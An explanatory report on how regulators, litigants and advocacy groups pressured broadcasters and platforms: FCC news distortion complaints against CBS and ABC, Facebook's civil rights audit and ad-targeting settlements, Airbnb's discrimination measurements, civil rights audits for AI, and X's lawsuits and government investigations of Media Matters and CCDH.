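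On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed all four complaints. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes them as writing that the agency would not be "a self-appointed, free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism". Six days later, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC reinstated the three complaints from the Center for American Rights, saying that its staff had dismissed them too early and on an insufficient record.

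It did not revive the Fox petition. The Media and Democracy Project appealed to the full commission in February 2025 and waited almost 17 months without a decision. In July 2026 the group asked the federal appeals court in Washington to order the commission to rule (Media and Democracy Project, 2026).

### What followed for CBS's owner and ABC's stations

CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's consent to transfer its broadcast licences in an $8 billion merger with Skydance Media. TheWrap's *Complaints of Bias, ‘News Distortion’ Against CBS, ABC and NBC Reinstated* reports that Carr said the complaint against CBS was likely to come up in that review. The Center for American Rights asked the FCC to attach conditions to the merger. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the same interview. Skydance then promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman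 to review complaints of bias at CBS and would have no diversity programmes. The FCC approved the merger that month without first deciding whether CBS had distorted the news.

It is hard to say how much the Center for American Rights contributed. It had asked for conditions, and Skydance made promises of that general kind, but the president was suing CBS at the same time and the company needed the merger. The complaint probably helped mainly by giving the FCC an official reason to examine CBS's journalism while the merger was pending.

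When ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August 2026, the FCC had not ruled on the WPVI complaint either. It had instead opened further inquiries, including one in March 2025 into whether Disney's diversity policies broke rules against employment discrimination. That September, after the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel commented on reactions to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back five days later.

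In April 2026 Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke about the First Lady. The next day the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for renewal within 30 days, although their licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. The official reason was the discrimination inquiry, though the order also mentioned the public interest. Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026) reported that, before that week, the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century and had never demanded one from every station owned by a network. The Center for American Rights then petitioned against the renewals, as did the Media Research Center, from which Bozell had developed the Parents Television Council.

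ABC told the court that these proceedings had already changed its programmes. It said no political candidate had appeared on its talk show *The View* since February 2026, when the FCC began asking about an appearance by a Texas Senate candidate, and that it had dropped clips it would otherwise have shown. ABC had an interest in describing the harm as serious, but anyone can check its claim about candidates against the show's guest list.

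On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review. She found that ABC was likely to prove unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, and wrote that "this is not a close case." *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026) reports that the FCC called her decision wrong on the facts and the law. She refused ABC's request for a wider order against formal or informal threats because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. Her order is temporary while the case continues. The review it stopped was separate from the original complaint about the debate.

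### Overdue enforcement, or choosing complainants by party

Carr's defenders can cite broadcasters' public obligations, as Judge Burger did in the WLBT case. Carr and his fellow Republican commissioner, Olivia Trusty, say that Congress clearly gave the FCC the power to enforce those obligations, according to TV Tech's *Ex-FCC Chairs Petition Agency to Stop Threatening ‘Broadcasters’ Free Speech’*. On this view, the rule remained valid even though earlier chairmen neglected it.

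Carr also denied favouring one side. In a letter to a Democratic member of Congress, which the FCC (2025) later released, he wrote that he had "merely followed agency precedent" and given the CBS complaint the same procedural footing his predecessors gave the Fox petition. His predecessors did open a public docket for that petition in August 2023. This precedent may explain why he invited comments on the CBS complaint, but not why he revived three dismissed complaints and left the fourth dismissed.

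The original dismissals were also open to doubt. The outgoing Democratic leadership issued all four together in its last days. Communications Daily's *Media and Democracy Project Appeals Dismissal of WTXF Petition* (2025) reported that the Media and Democracy Project itself called the rejection of its petition "politically manipulated" and intended to give the other three dismissals "a patina of impartiality". Not all Democrats had supported the petition against Fox. Pennsylvania's two Democratic senators wrote to the FCC in praise of WTXF.

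The four cases differed, which makes Carr's choice among them harder to judge. There were respectable reasons for rejecting the Fox petition: it asked for a much harsher penalty, and it largely concerned statements first made on a cable channel, which the FCC does not license. But it also included evidence from outside the broadcast, which news distortion complaints usually lack. Much of that evidence came from Fox's own internal messages, which had come out in the Dominion case. The complaint against ABC's station WPVI was mainly an objection to how journalists had moderated a debate. An official who cared only about the evidence might have revived the CBS complaint and left the Fox petition dismissed, but would have had trouble justifying reviving the ABC complaint.

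Carr did not always distinguish between cable and broadcasting either. In April 2025 he accused Comcast, which owned both NBC and the cable channel MSNBC, of misleading coverage of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whose deportation was in dispute. He reminded the company that its licensed operations had to serve the public interest, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker records. That month the Center for American Rights filed a complaint against NBC, ABC and CBS about the same story. Carr has also said he sees no need to enforce the equal-time rule on radio, where conservative hosts are prominent, although the rule covers radio too.

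The evidence favours the view that Carr selected complaints by their political target. The three revived complaints all concerned networks that the president had said should lose their licences, and the one left dismissed concerned Fox. AliKhan's finding of likely retaliation supports this reading, although she was ruling on the early renewals, not the complaints. Some prominent Republicans also objected, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called the threats against ABC "dangerous as hell".

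The Center for American Rights may have filed in good faith, and its complaint about CBS may have had substance. Its first complaint repeated objections that Trump had already made, so it may have had little effect on the FCC's choice of targets. But because the complaint came from outside the government, the FCC could present an inquiry into a network's journalism as a response to the public. Once the chairman agreed with it, the Center did not need the large number of complaints that the Parents Television Council had needed to persuade officials that the public was angry.

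### The attempt to repeal the news distortion policy

In November 2025, seven former FCC chairs and commissioners, five of them Republicans, and former senior staff petitioned the FCC to abolish its news distortion policy (Protect Democracy, *The FCC’s News Distortion Policy should be rescinded*, 2025). They argued that the policy had become a way to pressure broadcasters, and that a separate rule against dangerous hoaxes already covered the cases worth punishing. Repeal would have prevented officials of either party from using the policy, but it would also have left viewers without a remedy at the FCC for deliberately faked news that fell short of a dangerous hoax.

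The FCC did not respond for months, so in April 2026 the petitioners, joined by an association of broadcast journalists, asked the appeals court in Washington to compel a decision. The court ordered the FCC to reply by 22 June. On that day the head of its Media Bureau dismissed the petition without discussing whether the policy was lawful or useful. Sanjenis (2026), in *Petition for Special Relief to Repeal News Distortion Policy*, wrote that the petitioners had cited no rule permitting a "petition for special relief", and that the only such rule he could find applied to cable television. The petitioners were free to file again in another form.

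Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, objected in her *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal of Petition* (2026) that a staff letter shields the policy from the courts, because only a final decision by the commission can be appealed. The Media and Democracy Project had faced the same problem with its petition against Fox. Gomez offered to vote on the repeal petition, knowing she would probably lose, so that its supporters could appeal the decision.

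## The Facebook civil rights audit

Facebook doesn't need a licence from the FCC or anyone else, so groups that objected to its conduct could not oppose a licence renewal. Some pressed the company to investigate itself instead. A civil rights audit reviews how a company's products and policies affect groups protected by discrimination law, and companies usually commission one under outside pressure. Facebook's audit ran from May 2018 to July 2020. Facebook hired the auditors and could reject any of their recommendations.

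### From a housing advertisement to an audit

In October 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. Facebook's menus let the reporters hide it from anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. US law has banned racial preferences in housing advertisements since 1968. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook stops advertisers from using race to target ads*, Facebook talked to federal housing officials, members of Congress and New York's attorney general, then promised to block such targeting for housing, employment and credit.

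The promise covered only advertisements that Facebook identified as being in those categories. When ProPublica (2017) repeated the test a year later, Facebook again approved rental advertisements that excluded Black people and other protected groups. By then the company also faced a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Facebook*, over race and national origin discrimination in advertisements. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, whose members investigate housing discrimination, also sued Facebook.

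Other groups wanted a broader review. The Gazette reported that the Center for Media Justice, based in Oakland, had pushed for a civil rights audit since 2016. Facebook agreed in May 2018, less than two months after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The Center credited both its coalition's campaign and the scandal for the decision, which seems fair.

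Axios' *Facebook commits to civil rights audit, political bias review* (2018) reported that, on the same day, Facebook announced that Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, would examine complaints of bias against conservatives. Color of Change, a racial justice organisation that had campaigned for the audit, later objected to Kyl's report in *Facebook’s New “Anti-Conservative Bias” Report Undermines Ongoing Civil Rights Audit*. Kyl's review did not stop the auditors from working, but pairing the two reviews let Facebook treat unlawful discrimination and alleged political bias as comparable complaints.

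### What the auditors could see, and who controlled publication

Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive, led the audit with Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, a law firm known for discrimination cases. Murphy and Cacace (2020) wrote in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* that when the work began, Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and its top managers were not actively engaged. Pressure from advocates led Facebook to make that commitment and its top managers to become actively engaged.

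The turning point came in November 2018, when *The New York Times* revealed that Facebook had hired Definers, a public relations firm that tried to discredit the company's critics, including Color of Change, by linking them to the financier George Soros. Two weeks later, Color of Change's leaders met Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, and afterwards announced in *Facebook Agrees For First Time To Publicly Release Progress of Civil Rights* (Color Of Change, 2018) that the company would publish a progress report by the end of the year. Axios' *Facebook to offer early look at parts of civil rights audit* (2018) noted that Facebook had met none of the group's other demands, which included dismissing its top policy executive and releasing data on attempted voter suppression. Publication is still one of the clearest effects of outside pressure in this case, because Murphy, whom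 Facebook had hired, agreed with Color of Change that the pressure had caused it.

Facebook gave the auditors three full-time programme managers and part-time help from more than 15 other employees. The auditors interviewed over 100 civil rights organisations and watched content reviewers decide which posts to remove. The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp.

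The auditors still depended on the company for most of their facts. Facebook told them, for example, that it had removed 4.7 million pieces of content connected to organised hate in the first three months of 2020. They said they could not judge the figure without knowing how much hateful material Facebook had missed. They also lacked full details of Facebook's trials of fairness checks for AI systems, and said they could not assess whether those checks worked.

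### The reports of 2018 and 2019

The first report, which Sandberg (2018) introduced that December, dealt mostly with elections. Facebook had banned threats of violence related to voting and false claims about how to vote, such as a claim that people could vote through an app.

The June 2019 report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2019), shows the value of inside access. Civil rights groups had complained for years that Facebook mistook posts condemning racism for racist posts and deleted them. An investigation of such errors found that the reviewers' software did not always show a photograph with its caption, so a reviewer could see a racist image and miss the user's criticism of it. The software also asked reviewers to decide whether a post broke the rules before it asked them why.

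Facebook tried reversing the order, with questions about the post first and the decision last. By 2020 it considered the trial a success and planned to use the new order for all suspected hate speech in North America. Outsiders could have collected thousands of wrongly deleted posts without discovering that the screen layout had partly caused the errors.

Facebook also banned explicit praise of white nationalism in March 2019, after months of talks with the auditors, civil rights groups and other experts. The auditors called the ban a result of the audit but considered it too narrow, because users could still promote the same ideology if they avoided the terms "white nationalism" and "white separatism".

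### July 2020: what Facebook accepted and what it refused

The final report described some employees asking about civil rights before launching products, which Murphy said had not happened two years earlier. It also called Facebook's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". The company had acted on many of the auditors' detailed suggestions but not on several larger ones:

| What the auditors wanted | Facebook's position in July 2020 |
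|---|---|
| Remove the exception for humour from the hate speech rules | Done, with a narrower exception for satire |
| Protect people from a region, such as Central America, as well as from a single country | Done |
| Ban calls to harass someone | Agreed, with enforcement to begin that month |
| Ban support for white nationalist ideas even when a post avoids the term | Not done |
| Have staff review users' reports of voter interference | Not done, except when many users reported the same material |
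| Stop exempting politicians from fact-checking | Not done |
| Require every team that builds AI models to follow fairness guidance | Voluntary trials only |

Most of the changes Facebook accepted altered the wording of a rule or the instructions given to reviewers. The changes it refused would have cost more or limited what executives could decide about politicians.

Facebook said it did not have staff read reports of voter interference because, in the 2018 elections, most posts that users reported under this heading merely expressed political opinions they disliked. It also said its software had found more than 90% of the posts Facebook removed before any user reported them. The auditors replied that this figure doesn't account for posts that both the software and the company missed. They were right about that, although Facebook's concern about wasting reviewers' time was also reasonable.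 Having staff read a random sample of the reports would have shown how much the company was missing.

The auditors most harshly criticized Facebook's decisions about President Trump. In May 2020 he posted that Michigan had illegally sent out absentee ballots (later corrected to ballot applications), that Nevada's postal ballots were illegal, and that California was sending ballots to "anyone living in the state, no matter who they are". Facebook banned false statements about how to vote or register, but it left the posts up. It read the Michigan and Nevada claims as accusations against officials, and the California claim as loose shorthand for registered voters.

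Murphy and Cacace answered that voters may hesitate to use an official ballot if the president has told them it is illegal, and that a Californian who believed him might not register. Their argument is strongest for the California post, which made a checkable claim about who would receive a ballot. The posts about Michigan and Nevada mixed false claims with a legal opinion about state officials, and a rule that removed all such opinions would also silence people with genuine objections to how a state runs its elections.

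Facebook also left up Trump's post about the protests over George Floyd's murder, in which he wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts." It treated the post as a warning of government action, which its rules on violence allowed. The auditors called this reading dangerous because police may not shoot people merely for stealing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the company's restraint, saying platforms should not be "arbiters of truth." But the auditors pointed out that Facebook was already removing false claims about COVID-19.

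In each case, the auditors could not speak to the decision-makers until after the decision. After two years inside the company, the auditors could improve the rules, but when a rule affected the president, they had no more say than outside critics.

### What the lawsuits changed

The auditors listed Facebook's new advertising system among the audit's positive outcomes, but the company adopted it to settle lawsuits. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook, 2019) was part of a March 2019 deal that also resolved cases brought by the ACLU, the Communications Workers of America and individual job seekers. Facebook paid $5 million, according to Compliance Week. One of the lawsuits, *Mobley*, began eighteen months before the audit. The plaintiffs could force Facebook to answer their legal claims, whereas the auditors could only advise.

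The settlement required anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit to use a separate system that did not allow targeting by age, gender or postcode. The system automatically included a 15-mile radius around any location they chose, because a smaller area could match a segregated neighbourhood. The plaintiffs could test the system and object before Facebook added new targeting terms. Multichannel News' *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Complaints, Suits, Related to Ad Platform* reported that monitoring would continue through 2022.

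The audit itself contributed less to the changes in advertising. Facebook promised the auditors a public, searchable library of job and credit advertisements, whereas the settlement required one only for housing. Facebook also agreed to extend the changes to Canada.

Neither the settlement nor the audit fixed the second stage of advertising, in which Facebook's algorithm picks which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see the advertisement. The algorithm can favour one race or sex without instructions from anyone. The auditors cited research by Northeastern University and the non-profit group Upturn, which suggested that the algorithm Facebook used to find people resembling an advertiser's customers could still produce biased audiences after the company removed age, gender and postcode from its inputs. Facebook responded with workshops and consultations, which the auditors considered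 too slow.

The US government got further by suing over the same problem. In June 2022 it settled with Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company. Meta agreed to give up the lookalike tool and build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to reduce the difference between the two groups. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep that difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the court's oversight was due to last until June 2026.

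### The advertiser boycott

Color of Change, the NAACP, the Anti-Defamation League and other groups launched a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit on 17 June 2020, asking companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. More than 1,000 joined, including Unilever and Starbucks. Facebook had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses. Its revenue from July to September was $21.5 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, compared with 11% growth in the previous quarter. The pandemic boom in online shopping may have hidden a small loss from the boycott, but none is visible in the accounts. X, which relied more on large brands, later proved more vulnerable to advertisers leaving.

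The boycott may still have affected Facebook's decisions. On 26 June, the day Unilever said it would stop advertising, Facebook's share price fell by about 8% and Zuckerberg announced several new policies. Facebook would label posts about voting, tell users when it kept a rule-breaking post because it was newsworthy, and ban more advertisements that portrayed racial or immigrant groups as a threat. But the boycott was only one of several pressures. The auditors had been asking for tougher rules of this kind for over a year, and Facebook employees had staged a virtual walkout over Trump's posts at the start of June.

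Facebook's promise to hire a vice president for civil rights also likely came from both the boycott and the audit. The boycott's organisers wanted a senior executive with civil rights expertise, and civil rights groups had asked the auditors for a permanent structure from the beginning. The details of the job, which included a part in writing content rules, probably came mostly from the audit, while the boycott may have hurried the announcement. In *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (Sandberg, 2020), published with the final report, Facebook said that it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

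### What lasted at Meta

Facebook hired Roy Austin, a civil rights lawyer who had worked in the Obama administration, for the new post in January 2021. In November 2021 he published a progress report on 117 recommendations and commitments from the audit. Meta counted 65 as implemented and 42 as under way or continuing. It was still considering eight and had rejected two. Meta assessed its own progress, and a count like this gives a change to a help page the same weight as a change to how the company treats politicians.

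Facebook later revised one of the decisions that the auditors had condemned. In June 2021, after its Oversight Board ruled on Trump's suspended account, the company stopped presuming that politicians' posts were newsworthy enough to keep. The Board's ruling influenced this change more than the audit did.

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, so politicians' exemption from fact-checking, which the auditors had opposed, no longer mattered there. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, allowing users, for instance, to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Three days later Meta told employees that it was closing its diversity team and ending its programme for buying from diverse suppliers. In 2020 the auditors had praised Facebook's plan to spend $1 billion a year with such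 businesses.

Meta's Oversight Board said in April 2025 that the company had announced the content changes hastily, and it found no public evidence that Meta had first studied their effects on human rights. The auditors had recommended giving civil rights staff a say before such decisions. Meta's leaders could drop those recommendations in a week, but they could not drop the limits on housing advertisements while the settlements were in force.

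### Airbnb's measurements

Murphy had done similar work at Airbnb. Harvard researchers had sent Airbnb hosts requests from invented guests and found that guests with distinctively Black names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with white names. Airbnb hired Murphy to review its platform in 2016, and in 2020 it started Project Lighthouse, a measurement programme it developed with Color of Change and other groups.

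Airbnb's Project Lighthouse uses a guest's first name and profile photograph to estimate how other users are likely to perceive the guest's race. It then compares how often guests in each group succeed in booking after they click "Reserve". According to Airbnb's own description of the project, *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all*, the company protects privacy by analysing the results only in aggregate and not attaching a perceived race to anyone's account.

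Fortune (2022) reported that the 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests. Guests perceived as Black succeeded 91.4% of the time, those perceived as Latino or Asian 93.4%, and those perceived as white 94.1%. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) put the 2023 rates at 94.8% for Black guests and 96.2% for white guests, so the Black-white gap narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

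The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. Black guests failed to book about 46% more often than white guests in 2021 and about 37% more often in 2023. Much of the narrowing of the percentage-point gap came from booking success rates rising for everyone.

Skift (2022) reported that Airbnb had also made it easier for guests without reviews to use Instant Book, which confirms a stay without the host's approval. The success rate includes those bookings, so it can rise even if the hosts who still choose their guests are as biased as before. Guests still benefit, because fewer of them need a biased host's approval.

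Repeated measurement makes arguments like this possible. Facebook's audit produced three long reports but no comparable figure that anyone could check again in 2023, though hate speech is harder to count than bookings. Facebook told its auditors that it was studying Airbnb's approach. But Airbnb controls the data, and outsiders cannot repeat its calculations or make it publish the next set.

### Civil rights audits for AI

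No AI developer appears to have commissioned and published a civil rights audit of a chatbot or image generator. The nearest equivalents are audits of whole companies that also develop AI. Google published a review by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2023, the same month it first opened its chatbot to the public, so it contains little about how Google's chatbots treat people. Facebook's audit ended before the company released any chatbot like today's.

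OpenAI has come closer to Airbnb's method. In 2024 it tested whether ChatGPT answered users differently depending on the sex or race their names suggested, and reported that fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. But its own researchers ran the test, and no civil rights group chose the questions.

In 2022, more than half of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a civil rights audit, the first shareholder proposal to pass there in ten years, according to Fortune's *Investors are telling Apple to ‘think different’ about civil rights* (2022). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025) found that the number of AI shareholder proposals did not fall in 2025, even though the number of environmental and social proposals as a whole dropped sharply. Average support for AI proposals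 declined, but less than support for other environmental and social proposals.

Recent proposals mostly ask for reports or board oversight, which are weaker than an outside audit. Investors seeking formal oversight of AI at Alphabet, Google's parent, complained that the company had removed civil and human rights from the duties of two board committees in October 2025 (PRI, *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*). ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, lists another Alphabet proposal for 2026, about generative AI and algorithmic harm. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of the votes, so neither proposal can pass without their support.

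Other shareholders want companies to look for a different kind of bias. A proposal for Alphabet to report on AI discrimination against religious and political views received 0.46% of the vote. At IBM's 2026 meeting, shareholders proposed a report on whether trying to avoid "disparate impact" (worse results for one group, even if unintended) makes AI less accurate. Civil rights auditors normally treat disparate impact as a warning sign, so an "AI bias audit" could now mean nearly opposite things depending on who commissions it.

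Companies have also found it easier to keep such questions off the shareholder ballot. In *Shareholders' Stand*, Grogan-Fenn (2026) describes American companies excluding diversity proposals after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates shareholder votes, changed how it handles companies' requests to exclude proposals. Investors sued the telecommunications company AT&T in February 2026 for leaving out a diversity proposal.

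A law could require audits regardless of what shareholders or the company wanted. Democrats in Congress proposed one, the AI Civil Rights Act, in 2024 and reintroduced it in December 2025, but it has not passed. It would require independent audits of algorithms that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, before release and regularly afterwards. It would cover a chatbot that screens job applicants but probably not the same chatbot giving a teenager advice.

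## Media Matters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate: lawsuits, subpoenas and visa bans

X, formerly Twitter, sued two groups that criticised it in 2023. It had no control over either group, unlike Facebook with its auditors. Media Matters for America is a liberal group that monitors conservative media and began writing regularly about X after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), led by its British founder Imran Ahmed, studies hate and misinformation on large platforms and has since tested chatbots too. Officials in two states and at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later investigated Media Matters, and the State Department tried to make Ahmed deportable.

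### How the groups gathered their evidence

For a report in February 2023, CCDH used a scraping tool, which copies data from web pages automatically, to gather tweets from ten accounts that Musk had allowed back onto the platform. It estimated that the accounts could earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. In a simpler test that June, its researchers reported 100 hateful posts by paying subscribers and found 99 still up four days later.

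Media Matters published *As Musk endorses antisemitic conspiracy theory, X has been placing ads* on 16 November 2023, relying on screenshots of advertisements for Apple, Bravo, IBM, Oracle and Xfinity beside pro-Nazi posts. The article quoted an earlier assurance from X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, that brands were "protected from the risk of being next to" toxic posts.

X sued four days later and accused Media Matters of forcing the pairings. According to X's complaint, the group used an account that was more than 30 days old, because X filters the advertisements it shows to newer accounts, and that followed only extremists and large advertisers. The group then kept scrolling and refreshing, it alleged, and saw 13 to 15 times as many advertisements an hour as an ordinary user. X said that out of more than 500 million monthly users, only Media Matters had seen the IBM, Oracle and Comcast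 advertisements beside the posts, and only two users had seen Apple's.

Media Matters replied that its report was accurate. X called the screenshots manufactured but accepted in its complaint that its system had placed the advertisements where the screenshots showed them. Both accounts can be true. A single pairing disproves a promise that brands are protected from the risk, and looking for one with an unusual account is a reasonable way to test that promise. But the screenshots can't show how often ordinary users saw such pairings, and a reader of the headline might well have assumed it was often. Media Matters could have removed X's best argument by describing the account and saying how many advertisements it had scrolled past.

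Several advertisers left within days, but the report was only one reason. The day before it appeared, Musk had told a user who accused Jews of hating white people, "You have said the actual truth." Fortune (2023) reported that advertisers were calling X about both that post and their advertisements. IBM, which Media Matters had named, suspended its advertising at once and promised to investigate. Lionsgate, a film studio not named in the report, also left, according to OPB's *Advertiser exodus grows as Elon Musk's X struggles to calm concerns* (2023). The report probably prompted IBM's decision, but it cannot explain most of the fall in X's advertising revenue that year, because Media Matters published it with only six weeks of 2023 left. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against X's former sponsors* put that revenue at about $4.5 billion in 2022 and $2.2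 billion in 2023.

### Why a California judge dismissed the case against CCDH

X sued in four courts:

| Court | Defendant | Filed | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | CCDH | July 2023 | Dismissed in March 2024; X's appeal still pending in December 2025 |
| Texas | Media Matters, its reporter and its president | November 2023 | Trial due to start on 29 March 2027 |
| Ireland | Media Matters | December 2023 | Free to proceed since December 2025 |
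| Singapore | Media Matters | July 2024 | Halted in June 2026 in favour of the Texas case |

In the California case, X claimed that CCDH's scraping broke its terms of service, and asked for tens of millions of dollars to cover lost advertising. It did not claim defamation. Judge Charles Breyer saw that the damages did not match the claim, because if anything had driven advertisers away, it was what CCDH wrote about the posts, not the copying of them. A company that wants compensation for criticism has to show that the criticism was false. Breyer concluded that X had sued "to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp.", as Fortune (2024) reported.

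The Knight First Amendment Institute, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged the court to adopt this reasoning. The reasoning protects researchers less than the result suggests, because Breyer did not rule that they may scrape. X has since changed its terms to charge $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day, which would let it claim a fixed sum without mentioning lost advertisers.

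California also has a law against "SLAPPs", lawsuits meant to silence people by making them pay to defend themselves. That law let CCDH ask for an early dismissal. Texas has a similar law, but X sued Media Matters in federal court there, and federal courts in Texas do not apply it.

### Three lawsuits over one article

Neither X nor Media Matters had its headquarters in Texas when X sued there. Judge Reed O'Connor kept the case because Media Matters had "targeted" advertisers based in the state, including AT&T, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2024 he refused to dismiss X's claims of business disparagement and interference with its contracts. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so he did not decide whether Media Matters had misled anyone. The technology blog Techdirt argued in *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge*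 (2024) that Musk had effectively won anyway, because the case would keep costing Media Matters money.

X's subsidiaries sued in Ireland and Singapore over the same article. X said each subsidiary had suffered its own losses, The Straits Times reported, and the Singapore one claimed US$26 million. Judge Vince Chhabria in California doubted this, writing in April 2025 that the suits seemed "designed more to bully Media Matters and inflict financial hardship upon it" than to vindicate anyone's rights. He ordered X to stop the Irish case because the company's terms had required users to bring disputes in San Francisco.

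An appeals court lifted that order in December 2025. MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules* explains that Media Matters had defended itself in Ireland for more than a year before raising the San Francisco clause. Chhabria thought the group's first lawyers had "simply missed this issue".

The group did better in Singapore. According to The Online Citizen's *Singapore High Court stays X subsidiary's defamation suit against Media Matters* (2026), Judicial Commissioner Low Siew Ling found X's claims arguable but halted the case because most of the witnesses and evidence were in the United States. She also said the cost of flying witnesses in would strain a non-profit that was not "part of a large and well-financed corporate group" (Lum, 2026, *S’pore High Court halts defamation suit filed by X Corp*).

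Media Matters' lawyers said in March 2025 that the lawsuits had cost the group millions of dollars and led it to lay off more than a dozen employees, Michigan Public reported. Media Matters had reason to emphasise the damage, but the scale of the Texas case makes the claim plausible. By June 2026 the two sides had disclosed more than 400,000 documents, and the trial, first planned for April 2025, was still nine months away.

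### The state attorneys general

On 19 November 2023, Stephen Miller, who later became deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, wrote on X that fraud was a crime and that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied within hours that his team was looking into the matter. The next day, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation under a law against deceptive trade practices. Both states then sent Media Matters civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Paxton wanted its communications with possible sources at X, details of its spending and an account of how it reported its stories.

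Judge Amit Mehta in Washington blocked Texas's demand in April 2024 and Missouri's that August, finding in both cases that the state was probably retaliating against protected speech. Missouri dropped its investigation in February 2025, while Texas appealed and lost.

The appeal produced the most useful ruling for other watchdogs. Someone who receives a demand from an investigator can normally ignore it, but must wait until the investigator asks a court to enforce it before arguing that it is unlawful. Texas argued that Media Matters should have waited. But the group showed that the demand was already doing harm, because reporters were censoring themselves and other organisations had stopped working with them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a watchdog in this position can sue straight away. Otherwise an official could frighten it indefinitely by never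 going to court.

### The FTC's demand

In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, campaigned to become the agency's chairman. In a memo he promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and cited his record of standing up to the "radical left". Trump chose him, and Musk became an adviser to the president. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand for twenty categories of material, including its budgets, its method for evaluating news sources, the data and code behind its advertising studies, and everything that either side had disclosed in its litigation with X. The demand also covered documents on thirteen other groups that rate or track websites.

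Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on 15 August 2025. She wrote that it "should alarm all Americans when the Government retaliates" against people for taking part in public debate. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend her order during its appeal, but two of the three judges refused in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that its speech was protected, that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the demand. At this stage the FTC disputed only the last point, and it did not contest the accuracy of the 2023 article. The majority thought several facts together pointed to retaliation. The demand followed almost two years of lawsuits and investigations over the same article. Ferguson had talked about his targets in terms of their politics. In the months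 before the demand, he had hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth". The FTC had also omitted the legally required explanation of what conduct it was investigating and which law that conduct might have broken. It supplied one seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

Judge Justin Walker dissented. Ferguson had said that officials in the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts and might now pursue the same goal through advertisers. He had promised to investigate illegal boycotts and then did, sending demands to sixteen other organisations as well. Walker found no statement about Media Matters made before the investigation by anyone who took decisions at the FTC. By contrast, he quoted Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, more than forty times on Facebook, Amazon and other companies to show that officials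 often name their targets in advance. He dismissed the remarks of Musk, Miller and the three new employees because none of them had the power to issue the demand.

Walker's point about Ferguson's silence is a good one, and the majority said that Media Matters would still face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial. But his account doesn't explain why the FTC demanded the material it did. A watchdog's emails to advertisers are clearly relevant to whether advertisers colluded, but its methods of judging the news are much less relevant. The FTC could have argued that it would have sent the same demand even if Media Matters had never criticised X, but it did not, and it gave the court no way to compare this demand with the other sixteen.

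Civil liberties groups that do not share Media Matters' politics supported it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which often defends conservative speakers, filed a brief before the October ruling and another jointly with the ACLU in February 2026. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the second brief argued that the burdens of an investigation can be enough to punish a publisher.

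### The withdrawal, and NewsGuard

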